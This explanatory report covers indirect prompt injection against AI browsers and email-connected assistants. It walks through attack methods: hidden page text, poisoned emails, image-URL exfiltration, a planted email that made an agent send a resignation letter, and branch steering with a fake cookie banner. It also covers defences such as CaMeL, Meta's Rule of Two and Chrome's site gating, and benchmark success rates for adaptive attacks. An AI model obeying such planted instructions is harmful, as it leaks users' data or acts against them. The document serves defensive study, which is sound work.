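# Prompt injection against AI browsers and chatbots: from research demonstrations to real breaches

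## What indirect prompt injection is, and what would count as a breach

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email or a document. A model later reads that text while doing a task for someone else and follows the instructions as though its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need to log in to anything or access the victim's computer.

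Security researchers have known about the problem since 2022. It mattered less when a fooled chatbot could only say something silly, but companies have since connected models to mailboxes and built them into browsers, where they can click and type. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. It led to about a decade of compromises and data leaks before better defaults took hold, and he warned that "a similar wave of breaches may follow". It is hard to judge whether that wave has started, partly because people say an attack "worked" both when a researcher succeeds against a test account and when strangers lose their data.

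### One stream of text

A developer who builds a product on a language model mostly instructs it in ordinary English. These standing instructions, called the system prompt, might tell the model to translate whatever follows into French, or to answer only questions about deliveries. The product adds the user's input to the system prompt, and the model receives both "as a single command", according to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*. If the task needs outside material, the software fetches it and adds that too.

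The model receives one long run of tokens (words and pieces of words). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this run as containing the operator's rules, the user's request, the earlier conversation, any retrieved pages and the model's own working notes. Labels called role tags mark which text comes from the operator, which from the user, and which from tools, such as retrieved web pages. The tags also set an order of priority. Operator rules take priority over user requests, and the model should use text under the tool tag as information but never follow it as instructions.

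But the tags are part of the same input as everything else, and a model learns to follow them only imperfectly. No separate mechanism checks where an instruction came from before the model acts on it.

Planted instructions arrive through normal use, when the product fetches a page the user asked about. An attacker can leave text on a public site and use search-engine tricks to raise the site's ranking, or email someone whose assistant reads their inbox. The text can be invisible to a human reader, for instance white letters on a white background or a comment in the page's code that the browser never displays.

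Indirect prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024 a developer gave a demonstration chatbot the documentation that the programmer Simon Willison had written for a piece of software, then asked it the meaning of life. The chatbot answered as a witty gerbil. Willison's collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025), explain that his release notes included a sample request to play a gerbil. The search step retrieved that passage as the closest match to the question, and the model followed it.

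### Where the name came from, and what it leaves out

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence into French but followed the instructions in the sentence instead. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. (He has since said that he named the flaw but did not invent it.) Those examples were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user, who types instructions into a chatbot to make it break its operator's rules.

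*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for cases where somebody other than the user supplies the instructions. The researchers tested the idea in three settings, one of which was a set of mock applications on OpenAI models, with tools for searching, reading the open web page, and reading and sending email. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and the model could not reach any real system. In one run, the mock email assistant read a poisoned message, looked up the user's address book and forwarded the message to the contacts, much as a computer worm spreads.

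Another was a live product, Bing Chat, which could read the page open beside it in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in an invisible comment on a page stored on their own machine. One of them then played a journalist asking about the weather. The chatbot answered, asked friendly questions about the user's work, got a name, and offered a link with a special code that it claimed to have generated from that name. The planted instructions were to be persuasive without raising suspicion, and they specified no technique. Bing Chat at the time cut off users who typed known rule-breaking prompts, but Greshake and colleagues found that such prompts got through when the chatbot read them from a page. The last setting was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. Instructions planted in a code comment could change its suggestions, but had much less effect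 inside larger programs.

Direct and indirect prompt injection put different people at risk. A user who talks a shop's chatbot into breaking its rules is using direct injection against the shop. In indirect injection, the victim is usually the user, who made a reasonable request.

Jailbreaking is a third kind of attack, though people often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection. It means getting a model past the safety limits its maker trained into it, for example to extract a recipe for napalm. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if someone has combined trusted instructions with untrusted input. In practice the two can overlap, because some products keep their safety rules in the system prompt, and breaking those rules is both jailbreaking and prompt injection.

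The term "prompt injection" has never had a settled meaning. Pillar Security, a firm that sells AI security products, notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks for language-model software and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Schulhoff, who is active in the field, admits in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that he long misunderstood the distinction himself. A count of "prompt injection incidents" may therefore include many jailbreaks in which someone only got a chatbot to swear, so it is worth checking what was counted before treating the total as evidence about theft.

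### Three kinds of product

An AI browser is a web browser, or a browser extension, with a built-in model that reads pages and can click, type and navigate for the user, while a plain chatbot only answers. The model and the software that carry out a task across pages make up the browser agent. "Agent" here means roughly what it means in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026): a system that keeps track of a task over several steps, plans, and changes things in the world through tools.

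What a browser agent can do depends heavily on whether the user has logged in. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025 with a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He also described a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, which pauses the agent when the user looks away from the tab. Willison objected that choosing between modes requires ordinary users to make security decisions. He also tried a banking site and GitHub, and neither seemed to trigger watch mode.

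Anyone who can put words on a page the agent visits can plant instructions for it. The person who does so is often the site's owner. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched a large crawl of the public web for planted instructions. They traced 80.6% of the cases to site operators, 17.6% to outside contributors, such as people who post job adverts or marketplace listings, and 1.8% to commenters and other users. The last two groups are small, but they weaken the advice to stick to trusted sites, because a user who rightly trusts a marketplace may have no reason to trust everyone selling on it.

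A connected assistant is a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, with access to the user's email, files or other accounts. It can search and summarise them and, depending on the product, send messages or change documents. To target one, an attacker may need only the victim's email address. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together make data theft possible: private data, text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. An assistant that can read a mailbox and send from it has all three. Sending the stolen data out is called exfiltration, and it can be as inconspicuous as loading an image from a web address that contains the data.

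Customer-service chatbots are a different case. Companies offer them to the public to answer questions or handle orders and accounts. They read what customers type and any company records they can look up, and some can quote prices or change an order. The most likely attacker is a customer trying direct injection. Willison discusses the example of a buyer who asks a dealer's chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to talk it into a large discount. If this works, the dealer bears the loss. Other customers are at risk only if the chatbot can reach their records, or if it reads text that one customer wrote while serving another.

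### A page summary that opens the mail

Suppose a user is logged in to her webmail in an AI browser. She opens a cooking blog and asks for a summary of a post about bread. The browser sends the model the browser maker's rules, her request and the text of the post. The blog's owner has hidden a sentence in the post, in white text on a white background, telling AI agents to open the reader's mail before summarising.

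The model's next output may be a summary of the bread post, or it may be a command to go to the webmail address. The browser carries out that command because the agent acts only through commands from the model. The mailbox opens without a password because the user is already logged in, and the visit looks to the mail service like any other visit of hers. The subject lines on the screen then join the bread post in the model's input. In this harmless version, the agent goes back and writes the summary, and the user may notice a page flicker past.

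To do real harm, the attack would need a further instruction to copy something from the mailbox to a place where the blog's owner can read it. The attack can also fail at several points. The model may ignore the sentence on one visit and follow it on the next, because its responses vary. The browser may ask permission before leaving the page. In a logged-out mode, the agent would reach only a login screen. Willison's 2025 statement that a model would have "a very good chance" of obeying a planted request like this was an informed judgement, not a measured rate.

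### Five levels of evidence

Claims about prompt injection rest on very different kinds of fact, which fall into five levels:

1. **Proof of concept.** Researchers make an attack work on their own accounts or test data.
2. **Planted instructions in public.** Somebody finds text on live websites, or in real messages, that its author meant AI systems to obey.
3. **Obedience in the field.** A deployed product obeys instructions that a real third party planted.
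4. **Confirmed harm.** A victim outside any test loses data, money or something else of value.
5. **A major public breach.** People outside any test suffer large harm, the affected organisation, a regulator or a court confirms it, and prompt injection was a necessary step.

It is tempting to read these as a ladder, with each rung making the next one more or less inevitable. They aren't one.

Researchers who demonstrate an attack choose the product, the settings and the user's request, can usually keep trying until something works, and then tell the company. By June 2025 Willison could list more than a dozen products that researchers had shown to be open to data theft. The companies had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way the data got out. So a demonstration can reveal a real vulnerability that no criminal ever used. The mock applications that Greshake and colleagues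 built are even further from an incident, since they contained no real mail to steal.

Planted text on the public web shows that someone wants models to obey it, but much of it has nothing to do with theft. Khodayari and colleagues found site owners using it to keep AI systems away from their content or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. In their 5,200 trials across 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, when smaller models read pages as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was left in. Those controlled trials asked only for page summaries, so they are weak evidence about an agent with access to someone's mailbox, but they do show that not every planted instruction can be counted as a successful attack.

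A model can also obey an injected instruction harmlessly. Days after prompt injection got its name, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to announce that it would overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database, which reprints *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), fairly classifies this as a hijacking. It was direct injection against a live product, and the visible damage was embarrassment.

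A major breach differs from a single confirmed victim in scale. A planted email may affect one person, while a page that many people ask their browsers to summarise could affect far more if the attack works reliably and the company is slow to notice. There is no agreed threshold for "large" harm. Exposing thousands of people's private records would clearly qualify and exposing one person's holiday bookings would not, but cases in between are open to argument.

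The injection must also be a "necessary step", meaning the harm would not have happened without it. If a thief already had the victim's password and used an AI assistant only to search the mailbox faster, the harm would have happened anyway, so the case is an ordinary account theft. If the thief's only way in was a planted email whose instructions the assistant followed, the injection was necessary.

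Requiring confirmation will exclude some real breaches. A victim may never learn why private data got out, and a company can't establish the cause unless it kept a record of what the model read and did. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including a model's full input and output and every use of a tool.

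## Why models follow planted instructions, and whether design can prevent it

Good logs can show an organisation that its assistant followed planted instructions, but preventing this is harder. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI each wrote that complete prevention may never be possible. Developers can instead put the model inside ordinary software that limits what it can do when it goes wrong. Several research groups have built such systems, which so far suit narrow office tasks better than open-ended browsing.

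### No line between instructions and data

SQL injection has a clean fix, the parameterised query. A developer writes the database command in advance with a blank in it, and the software sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. If a visitor types a command into the surname box, the database searches for a customer with that text as their surname. It never runs the text, because it handles commands and values differently.

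David C argues that the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent in a language model, because the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line asking for approval. The recruiter's request and the candidate's line are both just text for the model to continue. David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have as complete a fix as SQL injection, and he has noticed that many people with a background in web security mistake it for a familiar problem.

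Developers can partly protect a model by training it to favour its operator's instructions, labelling outside text as such, or running a filter that looks for attacks. Each can lower the odds that the model obeys a planted instruction, but a filter has to cope with endless rewordings of the same request. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. If a filter caught 99% of attempts and each new wording had an independent chance of slipping past, an attacker who tried a hundred wordings would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure only illustrates how a high test score can mislead.

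OpenAI, which makes the ChatGPT Atlas browser, came to a similar view. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and describes firm guarantees as challenging. OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own browser, but the comparison with scams suits the company because it makes an open flaw sound like an ordinary risk of being online. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to find new attacks, trains the agent against them, and repeats the process.

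Both statements are arguments based on how present models work, not proofs, and both are about complete prevention. Email fraud has never gone away either, and people still use email. A lasting weakness is likely on this argument, but how much damage it will cause remains an open question.

### A deputy that strangers can instruct

Security engineers have an older name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy". Someone tricks a program that has more authority than they do into using that authority on their behalf. A hotel porter with keys to every room makes the same mistake when he opens a door for someone with a convincing story.

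Developers can fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

The services an agent uses can't easily catch the mistake, because the agent logs in with genuine credentials. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), notes that a valid credential might open a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. Chu, who reviewed 116 papers, traced every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". In security, a principal is a party on whose authority a program acts. Chu classified the papers alone, so a second reviewer should check such a uniform result.

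Browsers already have a strong defence in the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin (roughly, one site's address) from reading pages from another. No script on the cooking blog in the earlier example could read the webmail open in the reader's next tab. But the policy restricts only code that belongs to pages. The agent works for the user, so it can read the bread post and then open the mailbox, just as the user could. An instruction in the post could therefore make the agent read email that a script in the post couldn't reach. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a post from Google's Chrome security team, accepts that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's influence can effectively bypass the browser's separation between sites.

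One proposed rule is that when a model reads something from a party, its privileges drop to that party's level. David C takes the rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do in the user's account, which is nothing. That is safe, but it also rules out much of what people want from an email assistant, such as checking the calendar and answering the stranger.

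### Which harms need the whole trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out) explains data theft well. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an email tells an agent to forward the user's tax documents. The theft fails if the agent has no access to the documents, never reads strangers' mail or cannot send information out. The outgoing channel is the easiest of the three to underestimate, because even a link that the user clicks can carry data.

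Many other harms don't require an attacker to receive any data. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, imagined an email telling his assistant to delete all his messages. During testing, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The letter itself did the damage, and no secret reached an attacker.

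An unwanted purchase works the same way. The attacker needs a page the agent will read and an agent that can spend the user's money, perhaps through a shop account with a saved card. If the attacker is also the seller, they gain from the payment itself. An attacker who only wants a product recommended in a summary needs just the untrusted content. The trifecta is therefore too narrow as a general safety checklist, though it works as a warning about stolen data, which is how Willison offered it.

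Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the categories. It considers whether an agent processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate externally. "Change state" covers deleting, buying and posting. An agent that deletes the user's mail on a stranger's instruction has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two within one session, meaning one continuous run of model input. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

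Meta works through an email assistant to show the choices:

- **Drop A.** The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.
- **Drop B.** It works in a test environment with no sensitive data.
- **Drop C.** It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The rule can keep planted text from leading to the worst outcomes, but only if it is enforced well. The model is still as likely to follow planted instructions as before. A trusted friend can forward a message that contains them, and Meta warns that a user may blindly click through a confirmation. Meta also doesn't claim that the rule prevents lesser harms, such as misinformation in an answer.

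The rule is restrictive for a browser agent. A logged-in agent has all three properties from the start, because it reads untrusted web pages, has access to the user's accounts, and can change things by clicking and typing. Meta's own example of a browsing agent runs in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions, so it can do research but can't see the user's accounts. Meta does allow a one-way switch within a session, in which the agent browses first and then loses its ability to communicate before it touches internal systems. That could work for adding web research to private notes, but not for comparing hotels and then booking one.

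### CaMeL: plan first, read later

The most detailed reply to the pessimists is CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on the idea, from Willison's 2023 post, of splitting the work between two models. A privileged model decides what to do based on the user's request and never sees outside content, while a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

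The DeepMind researchers found a flaw in that division. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with them, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant will then send the document to the attacker even though the privileged model's plan was sound.

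In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL fixes the vulnerability, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a cut-down version of the Python language: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
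2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns one value, which must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the value with its origin and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. The interpreter also keeps track of which values came from which others.
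5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the tagged address. If the address is a trusted one, the interpreter sends the message. If not, it can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one, so the instruction has no effect. This property, control-flow integrity, means that outside text may influence which of the planned branches runs but can't add an action to the plan. If the attacker instead plants a false address for Bob, the plan's steps stay the same but it contains the wrong address, so the defence depends on the policy in the last step.

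Someone has to write those policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this, along with the risk that people who face constant approval requests will start approving everything. Willison shares this worry, though he calls CaMeL the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees. Even after two decades in application security, he finds such policies hard to reason about.

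CaMeL also checks each tool call only when it comes up, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. It has no natural way to express a rule such as "close every ticket you open", and it may run a long job almost to the end before finding that the last step breaks a rule. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL to check the whole plan before anything runs. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), a rival defence, CaMeL was also significantly slower than lightweight filters and prompt-based methods.

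A gap also opens when agents delegate tasks to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator was meant to get job applicants' details from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted a line in the database asking for the data to go to an outside email address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the orchestrator then put the summary, including the planted line, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats its caller as its user, so it took the planted line as a trusted instruction and wrote a plan that included an extra email.

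Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by sending outside text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repair. Ordinary CaMeL therefore still stopped nearly all of those attacks, even though its guarantee no longer held. The researchers also used no security policies, and one such as a fixed list of permitted recipients might have caught the stray email.

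### Labels that travel with the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and keeps those labels attached through every calculation. *CARI* (2026) describes two other such systems for AI agents, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, which attach security labels to an agent's data and enforce rules based on them. One label might record that a value came from an untrusted page, and another that only the user may see it. The software can then refuse to let an untrusted value determine the recipient of a payment, whatever the planted text says.

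This guarantee is narrow, but it holds if the labels and rules are correct. The software doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it applies the same restrictions to suspicious and harmless sentences.

The restriction also makes the agent less useful. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version, a value made from several sources takes the least trusted label among them, so an agent that combines a user's calendar with a stranger's invitation gets an untrusted result. If the rules then block every action based on untrusted results, the agent can't accept the invitation without asking the user. Somebody has to decide when a value is trustworthy enough to use, and a busy user may decide carelessly.

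Much of this work deliberately gives up some generality for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper's patterns constrain agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. That limit is reasonable for software that files expense claims, but it is harder to accept in an AI browser, which is sold on its ability to take on whatever the user thinks of.

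### Why browsing is the hard case

A planner that never sees outside content can still write a sensible program for email, because what "send" does and the information it needs are defined in advance. On a website, the planner has no advance information about where the buttons are, whether a cookie notice will cover them, or whether the user has already logged in. Browser agents therefore normally check the screen after every step, which gives planted text a chance to reach the planner each time.

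In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this by having the planner write a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. For example, one branch finds and dismisses a cookie notice if it is showing, and another carries on if it is not. The planner never receives the screen's contents. Instead, a quarantined model reports on the screen, a second check compares the report with the result specified in the plan, and the interpreter picks the branch.

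CaMeL's plans were much larger for tasks on a real desktop. They averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark of simulated office tools. Roughly half of each desktop plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, which is better than one might expect from an agent whose planner is blind. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of 109 tasks, and it counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, which matters more to someone using the agent to book a train ticket, the count was 31 tasks, or 28%. The quality of the planner mattered more than anything else in these tests, and the planners were models from 2025, so newer ones may well lose less performance.

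FIDES gave similar results when the researchers adapted it in the same way, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version. It used more because it calls the planner again before every action, with outside content hidden.

An attacker can still exploit even the giant plan. Foerster and colleagues built a fake cookie notice into an advertising banner. The plan said to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked the banner and landed on a site of the attacker's choosing. This attack, which they call branch steering, added no new action to the plan and left control-flow integrity intact. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both defenses.

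A policy would normally apply here, as it does to Bob's address. Software can check the recipient of a message against a list, but it can't as easily check a click at a point on the screen, which might log in, delete or buy something depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their systems without policies, so their results are a worst case for the approach.

The fixed plan is still worth a lot. An attacker who can only steer between existing branches can't turn a recipe search into a bank transfer if the plan has no bank transfer in it. Some requests, however, defeat the method by their nature. If a user tells the agent to follow the instructions on a page, the page has to determine the actions, and no planner can write them down without reading it. (Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, is a co-author of both this study and Peters-Gill and colleagues' work on multiple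 agents. He now works for a firm called AI Sequrity Company, so neither is an independent check on CaMeL.)

### What the browser makers have put in place

Google uses some of this research in Chrome, but not the whole design. In the version Parker described in December 2025, the main planning model still reads web pages, which he says leaves it vulnerable. Chrome relies on limits around the model for protection.

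The most important limit is on where the agent may go. For each task, a gating function decides which sites are relevant, and the full design sorts them into two groups called Agent Origin Sets. The agent may only read sites in one group, but may both read and act on sites in the other. The gating function must approve any new site before the planner can visit it. Chrome can also withhold embedded content from unrelated sites, such as an advert in a frame, so that the model never sees it. In the bread example, an agent asked to summarise a recipe should not need to open webmail, so the gating function would reject the request.

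Some of these checks are fixed rules. When the model composes a web address, Chrome allows only known public ones, which prevents stolen data from being hidden in the address. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits listed sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Other checks depend on models. The gate on new sites is a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that can veto proposed actions that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no raw page content, so a page can't give it instructions directly, but it can still make mistakes. Unlike the full design, Google's first release tracked only the sites on which the agent may act.

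Site limits help least when the planted text and the attack's target are on the same site. A user who asks an agent to handle her email has to let it read and act on her webmail, where strangers can send messages. The resignation letter attack needed access only to the mailbox. Chrome's remaining protections here are a classifier that scans pages for attacks, the critic, and a request for confirmation before the agent sends a message. Parker writes that the agent "will try to" pause before sending, which is weaker than a rule enforced by the browser.

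OpenAI's published measures for Atlas rely more on training and supervision. Fortune (2025) reported at launch that they included systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly, as well as the logged-out and watch modes described earlier. By December 2025, OpenAI had added a newly trained agent model and was telling users to check confirmation requests carefully. It also advised against broad requests, such as asking the agent to review all their email and take whatever action is needed.

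## Controlled tests of browser agents: how often attacks succeed

The protections in Chrome and Atlas can all fail, and researchers try to measure how often by attacking agents in a laboratory. Published attack success rates range from 0% to more than 95%. They depend on how well the model resists, how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker wants, and which safeguards are on.

### How a test is built

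The tester first sets up a sandbox, a sealed environment containing fake web pages, files, messages and private data. The tester then gives the agent an ordinary job, such as summarising a forum thread, and chooses a goal for the attacker, such as having a private file emailed to a stranger. The tester also plants text on a page that the agent will read while doing its job. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, calls the agent's job the user task and the attacker's goal the injection task.

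For many attack goals, a program can check whether the attack worked by inspecting the sandbox afterwards, for example to see whether a file left the outbox. It can't easily tell whether a summary has become misleading, so some benchmarks also use a language model as a judge.

Benchmarks also differ on whether the agent must complete the user's task for an attack to count as successful. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, uses the term "joint success" for a run in which the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's. AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tools, doesn't require this. Joint success is harder to achieve, but it is closer to what a thief wants, because a user whose task fails will probably check what the agent did.

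### Fixed, adaptive and repeated attacks

The easiest test to run replays a fixed list of attack texts. Using the same list for every model makes comparison easy. According to *AutoPI*, most published success rates still come from such lists. But a real attacker whose text fails can write another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the target's response to revise the text after each failure.

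In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued against testing defences with fixed lists of attacks. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. By tuning their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The title refers to the attacker's ability to design around a defence after it has been published or shipped.

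An attack may need little revision to succeed. *IterInject* (2026) tested 248 attack cases against each of four models running agents that use software tools, though not browsers. The starting text succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases. Revision raised the total to 635, and the first success came on average at about the third attempt. Attacks meant to steal data needed fewer revisions than those meant to do direct harm.

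Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from failure. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the filter in the earlier example, which stops 99% of attempts, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300.

The formula overstates the attacker's gain when some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half the scenarios in a test, and each attempt has a 2% chance in the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on each scenario would break only 43% of them.

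Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show this flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models for their makers. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, those last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%.

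Success rates also depend on whether they count attempts or scenarios. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude extension for Chrome against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. For Opus 4.5, it reported a success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. These rates count each attempt separately, so an attacker who succeeded exactly once in every environment would have scored only 1%. Several newer models have since superseded these figures, but the same ambiguity affects later figures.

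### What revision did to attacks from the live web

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more dangerous injections became after revision, in an experiment they call BrowseSafe-Adapt. Most of the original injections came from live websites. The researchers work at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University. Perplexity makes the AI browser Comet, and the paper also presents an attack detector that the team trained, so the company has some interest in showing that models need outside protection. None of the seven models the researchers attacked was Perplexity's own.

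The experiment covered 1,024 tasks. For each one, the researchers rebuilt a web page in a sandbox, gave the agent its job and defined in advance what would count as a successful attack. They tried the original injection first. If it failed, one language model analyzed the record of the run to find out why, and another rewrote the injection. The rewriting model could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The sandbox then reset for the next attempt, up to 64 in all.

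Without a safeguard, a process like this can produce 64 versions of one idea, so the software kept an archive of earlier attempts, grouped by strategy and by the part of the goal still missing. It favoured groups that had come closest to success, gave a bonus to those it had tried less often, and periodically returned to the original injection. Chen and colleagues cite MUZZLE for this selection rule. MUZZLE, an automated attacker for web agents that Syros, Rose and colleagues published in February 2026, also adapts its attacks to the target.

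The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The two middle columns of figures split the revised attacks by the attacker's goal, and the last column covers all of them.

| Target model | As written | Revised: goals that change application state | Revised: goals that alter the answer | Revised: all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 7.90 | 40.57 | 30.66 |
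| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 28.52 | 81.43 | 65.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 59.45 | 86.00 | 78.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 83.51 | 96.86 | 92.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 82.13 | 98.00 | 93.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 90.03 | 96.86 | 95.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 91.41 | 97.00 | 95.41 |

The injections rarely worked as originally written. A test using only those versions would have rated GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 about equally safe, with attacks succeeding roughly half a percent of the time against each, and Sonnet 5 less safe than both. After the injections were revised, they succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 than against either of the other models.

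The success rate against Kimi K2 rose more than repetition alone would explain. At 0.59% per attempt, 64 independent attempts would have succeeded on about 32% of its tasks. The measured rate was about three times that, so the attacker must have been learning. The same calculation for Sonnet 5 gives 73%, more than twice the measured rate, probably because many of its tasks were nearly impossible for this attacker to exploit, however often it tried.

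The split by goal is more relevant to breaches. An attack on the answer succeeds when the agent tells the user what the attacker wanted it to say. A state-changing attack has to alter something in the sandbox's applications, which is closer to the resignation letter described earlier. The percentages fit a set of 700 answer goals and 291 state-changing ones, with a small remainder, so the overall rates mostly measure corrupted answers. A false answer can hurt someone who acts on it, but it doesn't itself change anything in their accounts. Attacks on Sonnet 5 failed on more than 90% of the state-changing goals, while attacks on the five weakest models succeeded on 59% to 91% of them.

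The attacker beat Sonnet 5, the strongest of the seven models, on 314 tasks. On 284 of those, it also beat all six other models. This overlap suggests that some combinations of page, task and goal are hard to defend whichever model is used, perhaps because the attacker's goal looks so much like part of the user's request. The attacker tuned its text to each model separately, so a single web page might not have fooled all seven.

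The test design helped the attacker, which knew exactly which page the agent would read and what the user would ask for, and got a report on each failure. A criminal can rehearse on their own copy of a product but can't know what a stranger will ask it to do. The agents also ran in the researchers' sandbox, without the site limits, filters and confirmation requests that vendors add to their own browsers. On the other hand, 64 attempts is a small number for an attacker with money at stake.

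### Recognising an attack and resisting it

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models that can spot an injection will ignore it. They gave fifteen models the attacked pages in two tests. In one, the model only had to say whether the page contained an attack. In the other, it carried out the user's task on the same page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether it had followed the planted text. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that injection in the detection test.

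Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, failed in a more predictable way, missing the injection and then following it on 18.95% of pages.

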